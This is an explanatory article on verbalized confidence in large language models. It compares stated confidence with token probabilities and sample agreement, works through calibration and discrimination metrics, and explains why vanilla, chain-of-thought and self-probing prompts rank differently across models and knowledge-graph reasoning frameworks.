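# Verbalized confidence in large language models and why methods of eliciting it work unevenly across reasoning backbones

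## What verbalized confidence is

Verbalized confidence is the probability that a language model, in its reply, gives for its answer being correct. A user can ask for this probability in the same prompt as the question. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-3 is asked "What is 952 – 55?" and writes 897 as its answer and 61% as its confidence.

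We can judge whether a model's stated probabilities are trustworthy only over many questions. About 61% of the answers it gives with 61% confidence should be right. The answer here is right, but a single right answer is just as compatible with a stated confidence of 20% or 99%.

People want a confidence number because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A company that uses a model to sort product listings could accept the high-confidence labels and send the rest to a person, but if the confidence numbers were unreliable, it would accept wrong labels without noticing. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) shows a model that gives the wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and, when asked how sure it is, replies that it is "100% confident".

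Most work on verbalized confidence asks the model for a number, usually from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. A model can also express confidence in words such as "highly likely", which researchers then have to map onto probabilities.

### Two other sources of a confidence score

The stated number has two main rivals, and the word "confidence" gets used for all three.

One rival is the probability that the model assigns to the text of its answer. A language model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. So a probability for the answer exists before anyone asks for one. For an answer of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that follows some text $x$, it is the product

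$$P(a \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take its $n$-th root, the geometric mean. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6. Kim and Kang (2026) use the geometric mean in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* and call it token confidence.

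Token confidence measures how likely a string of words is, and only indirectly how likely the claim they make is to be true. Lin and colleagues point out that if a claim has many possible phrasings, each may get a low probability even when the model gives the claim itself strong support. A false sentence can also get a high probability when each word fits well after the ones before it. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows" in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* A stated probability directly expresses how likely the claim is to be true, though it may be inaccurate.

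A hybrid method is to show the model its answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability of the token "True". The question is about the claim, but the score is still a token probability, so computing it directly requires access to the model's token probabilities.

The other rival is agreement among repeated samples. Because the model picks tokens partly at random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. One asks it $M$ times and counts how often the replies $\hat{Y}_i$ match the answer $\tilde{Y}$ under test:

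$$C = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}.$$

If seven of ten replies to the subtraction question give 897, the confidence is 0.7. Matching replies are easy to count when they are numbers or multiple-choice letters, but with free text, a person or program has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

The three scores differ in the access they need. Researchers call a model a black box when they can see only its input and output text, and a white box when they can inspect its internals. Verbalized confidence and repeated sampling both work on a black box. Token probabilities fall between the two, because some companies return them through the model's programming interface and others don't. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists OpenAI,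 Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that don't, which often leaves developers with only the two black-box options. OpenAI's policy has varied by model. Some of its older models returned the probabilities, but a thread on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

The last column below gives each method's cost as a multiple of the cost of getting the label alone. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured these costs by having the open model Qwen3-32B classify short texts.

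| Score | What one reads | Access needed | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The number in the reply | Text only | 1.7× |
| Token confidence | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | 1.0× |
| Agreement among samples | Share of replies that match | Text only, several runs | 4.0× (four samples) |

The 1.7 figure probably overstates the usual overhead of stating a confidence number, because a class label is so short that a few extra tokens are a large proportional increase. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that verbalized confidence for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, takes about as much compute as a single ordinary run.

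The evidence suggests that verbalized confidence is not just a readout of the token probabilities. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, asked four models to add "certain" or "uncertain" to their answers and compared these labels with token probabilities. On individual answers, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.13 to 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Allowing only two words must explain part of this weakness, and the correlation was mostly much higher when they averaged over groups of answers. But studies that ask for a number also find a gap. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the average token confidence on the same questions.

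### The models that people ask

After pretraining, a language model has only learned to continue text, and it may continue a question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with suitable replies, so it tends to give both an answer and a probability when a prompt asks for them.

Training on human preferences usually comes next. People compare replies, and the developer adjusts the model toward the kind they prefer, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This can make the token probabilities less reliable. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Just Ask for Calibration* that preference training rewards a model for concentrating probability on the preferred answer, whereas the first round of training rewards it for matching how often each continuation occurs. They found that the preference-trained version of Llama-2-70B,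 an open model from Meta, had less reliable token probabilities than the original.

Reasoning models came later. Their developers train them to write a long chain of thought before they answer, which users often don't see. In one sample reply from Microsoft's documentation for these models, 1,792 of the 2,919 tokens that GPT-5 generated were hidden reasoning.

### From training to prompting

The first work treated stated confidence as a skill that a model had to learn. In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a target confidence. The target was GPT-3's success rate on problems of the same type. They acknowledge that this label is rough, since it would give "10 × 10 = 100" a low confidence because GPT-3 does poorly on most two-digit multiplications. They then tested the model on kinds of problem that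 this training had not included.

The model's stated confidence was more accurate than token probabilities on one set of questions and less accurate on another. The score was the mean squared error between the probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. On questions with several correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", the stated numbers scored 22.0 (in percentage terms) and token probabilities scored 37.4. On multiplication and division, the stated numbers scored 15.5 and token probabilities scored 10.4. Giving every multiplication and division question the same fixed confidence scored 15.3, about as good as the numbers the model had learned to state.

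In 2023, Tian and colleagues asked models to state their confidence without training them to do so. They tested five preference-trained models on three sets of factual questions and found that the stated numbers were often better calibrated than the models' conditional probabilities. They mainly measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.140 with conditional probabilities and 0.068 with stated confidence. On the science exam questions in SciQ, stated confidence in a single guess lowered the ECE only slightly, from 0.256 to 0.234, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered it to 0.065.

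The finding became the standard argument for asking a model outright, but it did not hold for every model. Claude 1's stated numbers were worse than its conditional probabilities on SciQ, at 0.265 against 0.216. For the preference-trained Llama-2-70B, the ECE improved, but the stated numbers were less useful for picking out the right answers on two of the three question sets. The conditional probabilities that stated confidence beat were also, in practice, measures of agreement among samples. Most of these companies didn't release token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated the conditional probability of an answer by sampling ten replies and taking the share of the most common one.

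A year later, Ni and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using real token probabilities. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, ChatGPT's "certain" or "uncertain" matched the correctness of its answer 53% of the time, while a cutoff on its token probabilities did so 67% of the time. The comparison somewhat favored token probabilities, because they tuned the cutoff on a sample of the same questions and made no similar adjustment to the stated confidence.

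Kim and Kang later showed that this kind of comparison can depend on how token confidence is measured. They tested five open models on four question sets, for 20 settings in total. In each setting, they kept the answers and stated confidences fixed and changed only the text placed before the answer when measuring its token probability. On average, a right answer had higher token confidence than a wrong one 57% of the time when the answer followed the bare question, and 76% when it followed the prompt that had produced it. The figure for stated confidence was 70%, better than one version of token confidence and worse than the other. Whether stated or token confidence had the better ECE also changed with the preceding text in 8 of the 20 settings. Tian and colleagues' result is best read as a finding about certain models in 2023 and one way of measuring them. It doesn't establish that stated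 confidence is better in general.

Xiong and colleagues compared prompts for eliciting confidence on five language models, from the small open model Vicuna to GPT-4. Three of those prompts recur in later work. In vanilla prompting, the model gives its answer and confidence together. In chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, it reasons first and then gives both. In self-probing, it sees its own answer in a second step and estimates how likely that answer is to be correct. No technique in the study, including several based on repeated sampling, consistently beat the others.

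### Two meanings of "backbone"

The claim that the best prompt depends on the backbone means that it depends on the system that produces the answer, but "backbone" has two meanings here.

In most of the literature, "backbone" means the language model. Swapping Vicuna for GPT-4 while keeping the same prompts changes the backbone, and with it the model's knowledge, its training and the way it tends to write numbers.

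*Double-Calibration* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses "reasoning backbone" to mean the reasoning framework, which is the procedure around the language model, rather than the model itself. The paper studies questions whose answers lie in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as that Belle is a sibling of Snoopy. Its main table tests each of the three prompts with several frameworks. In the plainest framework, the model answers alone. In RoG, it also receives chains of linked facts that lead from the subject of the question toward possible answers. SubgraphRAG supplies a wider section of the graph. The remaining rows are versions of the paper's own framework, DoublyCal, which attaches a confidence to each piece of evidence. In every row, the final answer is written by GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old by 2026.

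So the backbones in that table differ in what the model reads before it answers, while the model itself stays the same. The same paper also uses the word in its ordinary sense when an appendix compares three small language models as the "backbone" of the component that fetches evidence. The distinction matters for any explanation because evidence that two language models respond differently to self-probing doesn't show that one language model will respond differently once it can consult a knowledge graph, and the reverse doesn't follow either.

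Lu and colleagues make their claim about the frameworks. They write that the efficacy of the three prompts "varies across reasoning backbones, with none proving universally dominant". As a possible cause, they suggest that the methods may be subject to the "inherent overconfidence" of language models, a built-in tendency to state more confidence than their accuracy warrants. The efficacy could vary even if overconfidence isn't the cause. Does the ranking of the prompts change from one backbone to another, in either sense of "backbone", and if so, is overconfidence the reason?

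## Calibration and discrimination

We can rank prompts by the calibration and discrimination of the confidence numbers they produce. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, and discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

A company that uses a model to sort product listings needs both discrimination and calibration. If discrimination is good, most of the wrong labels will be among the low-confidence ones the company sends to a person. Good calibration lets the company use the confidence numbers to estimate how many of the labels it accepts are wrong.

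A model can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two imaginary models. Model A always states 90% and is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find the wrong answers. Model B is right 80% of the time, and it states 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Someone who accepts only its 95% answers will never accept a wrong one. But its calibration is poor, because its 95% answers are always right and its 60% answers are always wrong. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which confidence is 100% for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one.

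### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

No finite test can check every $p$, so researchers group answers of similar confidence into bins, usually by cutting the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ equal intervals. For each bin $B_m$, they compare the share of right answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, with the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. Expected calibration error then averages the absolute gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the $N$ answers:

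$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model gives these ten answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

With ten equal-width bins, each of the three values falls in its own bin, and

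$$\text{ECE} = 0.4 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.35 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.25.$$

The choice of bins can change the result. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry et al., 2019) points out that when most confidences are high, one or two bins typically account for most of the ECE. Errors can also cancel inside a bin. If half the answers in the top bin have 92% confidence and are all right, and the other half have 100% confidence and are right 92% of the time, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 96%, so it adds nothing to the ECE even though the confidence in each half is off by 8 points.

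Nixon and colleagues therefore introduced adaptive calibration error (ACE), which gives every bin the same number of answers. Their version also averages over the classes that a classifier chooses among. When each answer has a single confidence, that average drops out, and with $R$ bins the formula is

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \bigl|\text{acc}(r) - \text{conf}(r)\bigr|.$$

Splitting the answers above into two bins of five puts one of the four 0.85 answers in the upper bin with the 0.95 answers. The choice of which one is arbitrary. If it is a right answer, the gaps are 0.13 in the upper bin and 0.37 in the lower. If it is a wrong answer, they are 0.33 and 0.17. The ACE is 0.25 in both cases.

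Small samples also inflate these errors. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 80% confidence. It will get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, and the absolute gap between its confidence and accuracy will average about 0.10, though the true gap is zero. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) shows that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that equal-size bins estimate the true error more accurately than equal-width ones. A small difference in ECE between two prompts may therefore reflect only the choice of bins or the sample size.

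### Measuring discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, one moves a confidence cutoff from high to low and plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For $n_+$ right answers with confidences $c_i^+$ and $n_-$ wrong ones with confidences $c_j^-$,

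$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i=1}^{n_+} \sum_{j=1}^{n_-} \Bigl[\mathbb{1}\{c_i^+ > c_j^-\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\{c_i^+ = c_j^-\}\Bigr].$$

An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, while random confidence scores average 0.5. Six of the ten answers above are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 11 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 5. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is $(11 + 4)/24 = 0.625$.

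The half credit for ties matters a lot for verbalized confidence, because models often state the same few numbers. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only strict wins, so it would give these answers $11/24 = 0.46$, which looks worse than guessing.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving all ten numbers would leave it at 0.625, so it doesn't measure overconfidence. ECE doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Lu and colleagues report only ECE and ACE, with ten bins each, so their comparison of prompts covers calibration but not discrimination. Their prompts also let the model list several answers with a confidence for each, so the accuracy used in their ECE is presumably the share of listed answers that are right, rather than the share of questions answered correctly.

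### The Brier score

The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the mean squared error that Lin and colleagues used to score GPT-3. If $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

A wrong answer at 0.95 confidence adds $0.95^2 = 0.9025$ to the sum, and a right one adds $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. The sum over the ten answers is 2.945, so the score is 0.2945. The expected score is lowest, and so best, when each confidence equals the true probability that the answer is right.

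If every answer in a group has the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts. Write $a$ for overall accuracy, and $n_k$, $c_k$ and $a_k$ for the size, confidence and accuracy of group $k$:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

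Reliability is a squared version of calibration error. Resolution is a form of discrimination because it is large when accuracy varies widely between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. For the ten answers, reliability is 0.0695, resolution is 0.015 and uncertainty is 0.24, so the Brier score is $0.0695 - 0.015 + 0.24 = 0.2945$. Resolution is low, so these confidence levels do little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

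In real data, too, good calibration and good discrimination do not always occur together. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared confidence scores on 842 answers from small open Qwen models, which answered 28% correctly. For verbalized confidence, the models chose among five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The researchers converted these labels to probabilities and recalibrated them.

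| Score | ECE (10 bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Verbalized confidence had half the calibration error but also half the resolution, and its Brier score was worse. Ghosh and colleagues explain that it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy, like a weather forecaster who predicts the average chance of rain every day. They also scored a classifier trained on the models' internal activations. With ten bins, the classifier's ECE was 0.034, nearly tied with verbalized confidence, but with 15 bins it was 0.050, compared with 0.037 for verbalized confidence.

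### Why ECE depends on how hard the questions are

Suppose average confidence is at least as high as accuracy in every bin. Each absolute gap is then just confidence minus accuracy, and the bins add up to the overall averages:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\text{conf}(B_m) - \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\text{acc}(B_m) = \bar{c} - a,$$

where $\bar{c}$ is mean confidence. In the ten-answer example, mean confidence is 0.85 and accuracy is 0.60, which gives 0.25 again. The same argument explains why the ACE didn't depend on which answer moved up. For a model that is overconfident in every bin, ECE contains no information beyond these two averages.

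Now suppose that every answer gets the same confidence $c$. All the answers share one bin, so

$$\text{ECE} = |c - a|.$$

If a model gives every answer the same confidence $c$, every pair of a right and a wrong answer ties, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. If $c$ also equals the model's accuracy, the ECE is zero even though the confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC and the Brier score alongside ECE for this reason.

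Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-4 the grade-school math problems in GSM8K with a chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt. It got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence in every answer, so its ECE was $1 - 0.936 = 0.064$, which looks excellent. But its AUROC must have been 0.5, because identical confidence scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. With vanilla prompting on the same problems, GPT-4 had a much worse ECE, 0.310, but a much better AUROC, 0.810.

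Xiong and colleagues saw a milder version of this more widely. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting raised accuracy while stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100%. This brought accuracy closer to confidence and lowered expected calibration error (ECE), but the models had not necessarily become better at judging their answers.

ECE depends partly on how hard the questions are for the backbone. If a model always states 100% confidence, its ECE is 0.06 on questions it gets right 94% of the time and 0.40 on questions it gets right 60% of the time. Switching to a stronger language model, or adding a reasoning framework that supplies useful evidence, would lower the ECE by raising accuracy, even if the stated confidence stayed the same.

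The dependence is only partial because a model can lower its confidence on harder questions. If confidence fell as much as accuracy, the gap between them wouldn't grow, but in practice confidence often falls much less. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested a version of the open model Qwen3-8B that they trained with a reward for good calibration. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

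Xiong and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 with vanilla prompting show how misleading ECE can be on its own. The ECE was 0.660 on GSM8K and 0.224 on SVAMP, a set of simpler arithmetic word problems. The AUROC was 0.650 on GSM8K and 0.632 on SVAMP. GPT-3.5's confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well on both, although ECE alone would suggest that it was far more useful on SVAMP.

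### The signed gap

ECE also hides the direction of the error. The signed gap keeps it:

$$\text{signed gap} = \bar{c} - a.$$

A positive value means overconfidence on average, and a negative value means underconfidence. *Overconfidence is Key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) proposes Net Calibration Error for the same purpose.

The direction of miscalibration matters because ECE can fall without confidence becoming more realistic. *Not One Belief* (2026) measured a model's verbalized confidence before and after a user tried to persuade it. ECE fell from 0.50 to 0.38, but the model remained underconfident, and slightly more so after the attempt. Mean confidence was 0.28 against an accuracy of 0.59 before the attempt and 0.10 against 0.44 after it, so the signed gap went from −0.31 to −0.34.

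The signed gap needs no bins, but it can hide errors that cancel. Cacioli's Model B has a mean confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.80, so its signed gap is only 0.08. Its ECE is 0.16, because it is underconfident when it states 95% and overconfident when it states 60%. ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of the signed gap, and it is larger exactly when some bins are overconfident and others underconfident. Reporting both would therefore show whether a poor ECE comes from overconfidence alone.

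### Separating self-monitoring from accuracy

AUROC doesn't penalize a model for stating confidence that is too high, but one model can still have a lower AUROC than another just because it is worse at the task. Servajean and Servajean explain that the evidence a model has for choosing an answer also limits how well it can judge that answer. If the evidence is weak, right and wrong answers look alike, and even a model that makes the best use of it can't achieve a high AUROC.

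Psychologists deal with this problem using signal detection theory, which treats each decision as a reading of noisy evidence. Take a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. Let $H$ be the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and $F$ the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. Its sensitivity to the difference is

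$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. If $H$ is 0.84 and $F$ is 0.16, $d'$ is about 2. If the model guesses, $H$ equals $F$ and $d'$ is 0.

Meta-$d'$ works backward from the confidence ratings. It is the $d'$ that an ideal observer, one that uses all its evidence when rating its confidence, would need to produce the ratings that the model gave. Dividing it by the actual $d'$ gives metacognitive efficiency, or the M-ratio:

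$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}.$$

A model with a $d'$ of 2 and a meta-$d'$ of 1.5 has an M-ratio of 1.5/2 = 0.75. An M-ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings use all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower value means they use only part of it.

Servajean and Servajean measured M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model judged at least 10,000 sentences on each of three tasks and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The tasks were to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the confidence ratings reflected much but not all of the available evidence.

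AUROC closely followed $d'$, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks while the M-ratio didn't, which suggests that the differences in AUROC mostly came from how well the models did the tasks. The two measures can also rank confidence differently. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio when judging sentiment than Mistral had when distinguishing speech from writing.

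Meta-$d'$ relies on stronger assumptions than AUROC does. The standard version assumes that the evidence for each of the two answers follows a normal distribution with the same variance. Servajean and Servajean also note that recent work has questioned whether the M-ratio is fully independent of task performance.

The bigger obstacle is that the method needs a task with two possible answers, and most research on verbalized confidence uses open questions. Cacioli argues that the M-ratio has no clear meaning there. One could treat "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, but then $d'$ and meta-$d'$ would both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and their ratio would be close to 1 whatever the model did. Cacioli had used the M-ratio this way in an earlier version of the paper and replaced it with an information measure that works for any kind of question:

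$$\text{meta-}I_{2r} = \frac{I(\text{correctness};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}.$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before one sees the confidence, and the numerator is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. For the ten answers above, the ratio is about 0.05, or 5% of the uncertainty. Small samples inflate this measure, so Cacioli subtracts the value that randomly shuffled confidences would give.

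The measure needs no assumption about normal distributions, but it may add little in practice. When Cacioli used it to score the token probabilities of four open models on two sets of factual questions, it ranked the models in the same order as AUROC on both sets.

Cacioli's paper also shows how much all these measures depend on marking the answers correctly. Earlier versions reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. But the automatic marker often rejected right answers that appeared inside a longer sentence, and it missed 53% of one model's right answers. After Cacioli improved the marker, ranking the models by how informative their confidence was no longer gave the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy.

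Even a measure that fully corrected for accuracy wouldn't show why a model discriminates well. A model could get a high AUROC if its confidence tracked only how hard questions generally are, rather than whether it could answer them itself. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by comparing saved versions of the same model from different stages of its training. It used questions that one version got right and another got wrong, so that question difficulty alone couldn't explain a difference in confidence.

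For the open model Marin 8B on Jeopardy questions, confidence based on the probability of the generated answer had an AUROC of 0.886 on all questions but 0.760 on a selected subset. Part of the drop is probably due to the subset being a harder test, since even a confidence estimator trained on the later versions fell from 0.890 to 0.825. The rest of the drop suggests that some apparent self-monitoring is recognition of hard questions.

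## Three ways of asking for confidence

Vanilla prompting, chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting and self-probing differ mainly in the text that comes before the confidence number. A language model generates each token based on the text before it, so these differences can change the number even when the question and answer stay the same.

An arithmetic example from Xiong and colleagues shows the differences. A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white fiber, and the model has to work out the total, which is 3 bolts.

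### Vanilla prompting

For Vanilla prompting, Xiong and colleagues tell the model to read the question and give its answer and its confidence in that answer, as a number from 0 to 100, with no explanation. They define confidence as how likely the model thinks its answer is to be true. In their example, the model's whole reply to the robe question is "3, 85%".

In vanilla prompting, the model writes a confidence score, such as 85, after text that contains the instructions, the question and the answer, but no reasoning. The method therefore relies on the model being able to estimate its chance of being right without working anything out in writing. It also takes the least compute of the three methods, since it needs only one prompt and a reply of a few tokens.

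### Chain-of-thought prompting

The CoT prompt adds a request to analyze the question step by step, and its reply format puts an explanation before the answer and the confidence. For the robe question, a model might write that half of 2 is 1 and that 2 + 1 = 3, then answer 3 with 95% confidence.

Xiong and colleagues tried this because understanding a problem better may help one judge one's own certainty. This could work if the reasoning exposes a weak point, such as a step the model had to guess. But the reasoning also leads up to the answer, so most of it will support that answer. If the model misread "half" as "twice", it would write that 2 + 4 = 6 and then state its confidence right after a coherent argument for 6.

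CoT also changes the answers. GPT-3.5 got 28% of the GSM8K math problems right with the Vanilla prompt and 80% with CoT, but its accuracy on business ethics questions fell from 67% to 61%. Comparing the two prompts therefore means comparing confidence in two different sets of answers. The difference between the prompts is less clear for reasoning models, which write a chain of thought whether or not the prompt asks for one.

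CoT uses more tokens than Vanilla because the model has to write out its reasoning. Lu and colleagues counted only input tokens, and their CoT prompt is just one sentence longer than their Vanilla prompt, so the two methods appear to use about the same number of tokens in their comparison.

### Self-probing

For self-probing, Xiong and colleagues get the answer in one chat session and then open a new one. There they show the model the robe question with 3 as a "possible answer" and ask it to reason briefly before stating how likely that answer is to be correct.

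They also specify that the probability should be for the answer shown, even if the model now reaches a different one. If the first session had produced 4 and the model calculates a total of 3 in the second, it should state low confidence in 4, however sure it is of 3.

The method is based on the observation that people often find mistakes more easily in someone else's answer than in their own, because they get fixated on one line of thinking. It opens a new session so that the model has to judge the answer without the reasoning that led to it.

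Self-probing adds a second step to Vanilla prompting and has the model reason before it gives a number. If it produces better confidence numbers, either change could be responsible. Tian and colleagues tested several combinations on ChatGPT, though always within a single dialogue. Reasoning didn't noticeably improve calibration, whether it came before the answer or just before the probability. Moving the request for a probability to a second turn made calibration worse when the model gave a single guess. ECE rose from 0.068 to 0.131 on TriviaQA, from 0.234 to 0.340 on SciQ, and from 0.389 to 0.431 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

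Self-probing needs two calls to the model. Lu and colleagues found that it takes about twice as many input tokens as Vanilla prompting or CoT. In their version, the second call repeats the first prompt, including any evidence from the knowledge graph, so the token count depends heavily on the length of that evidence. Self-probing with RoG's short chains of facts used fewer input tokens than Vanilla prompting with SubgraphRAG's larger sections of the graph.

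### How the prompts differ between papers

Lu and colleagues use the same three names as Xiong and colleagues, but their prompts are different.

| Method | Paper | Answers requested | Text before the confidence number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Xiong and colleagues | One | Question and answer |
| Vanilla | Lu and colleagues | All possible answers | Question, any evidence, and answer |
| CoT | Xiong and colleagues | One | Question, reasoning and answer |
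| CoT | Lu and colleagues | All possible answers | Question, any evidence, any reasoning, and answer |
| Self-probing | Xiong and colleagues | One | Question and answer in a new session, then reasoning |
| Self-probing | Lu and colleagues | All possible answers | The whole first exchange, then reasoning |

The CoT prompts differ in how firmly they ask for reasoning. Xiong and colleagues reserve a place for it in the reply. Lu and colleagues add "Let's think it step by step" to their Vanilla prompt, which asks for the answers and confidences as a JSON string. That format has no place for the reasoning, so a model could skip it.

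The results are compatible with that. When GPT-3.5-turbo answered without a knowledge graph, the share of WebQSP questions for which it listed at least one right answer rose only from 74.7% with Vanilla prompting to 75.4% with CoT. But these questions mostly ask for facts, and written reasoning may not help much if the model doesn't know the fact.

The two versions of self-probing differ in whose answer the model seems to be judging. Xiong and colleagues start a new session and include the answer in the user's message. Lu and colleagues ask for the confidence in a second turn of the same dialogue, so the answer is part of the model's earlier reply.

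Whether an answer appears in the model's own turn or in the user's message can have a large effect on the confidence the model reports. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. They presented each of the four options as the answer, either in the model's turn or in the user's message, and then asked for a confidence from 0% to 100%. On average, confidence was 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the model's turn, and expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.18 higher.

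The effect ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 to 35 points for the larger Qwen3. For GPT-5.2, tested separately, it was 11 points. The paper calls this an "ownership bias" and suggests that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it.

Some of the gap may come from wording, because they asked how confident the model was that "your answer" was correct when the answer was in the model's turn, but asked about "the answer" when it was in the user's message. The models also had to judge options they might never have chosen, three quarters of which were wrong. But on a version of MMLU without listed options, confidence was still 16.5 points higher on average when the answer was in the model's turn.

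If GPT-3.5-turbo behaves like these models, Lu and colleagues' self-probing should produce higher confidence than Xiong and colleagues' version on the same answers, though neither paper tested this. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a number without reasoning, so it isn't clear how much of the gap would remain if the model analyzed the answer first. Still, a poor result for self-probing in the same dialogue as the answer is weak evidence against self-probing in a new session.

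### Top-K and Multi-Step prompting

Lu and colleagues' Vanilla prompt also resembles Top-K prompting, which other papers treat as an alternative to Vanilla prompting. In Top-K prompting, which Tian and colleagues introduced, the model gives its $K$ best guesses with a probability for each. The guess with the highest probability counts as its answer.

The idea comes from psychology, where researchers found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before they respond. For the robe question with $K = 2$, a model might give 3 a probability of 80% and 4 a probability of 15%. Having to name a second answer may keep the model from giving nearly all the probability to the first.

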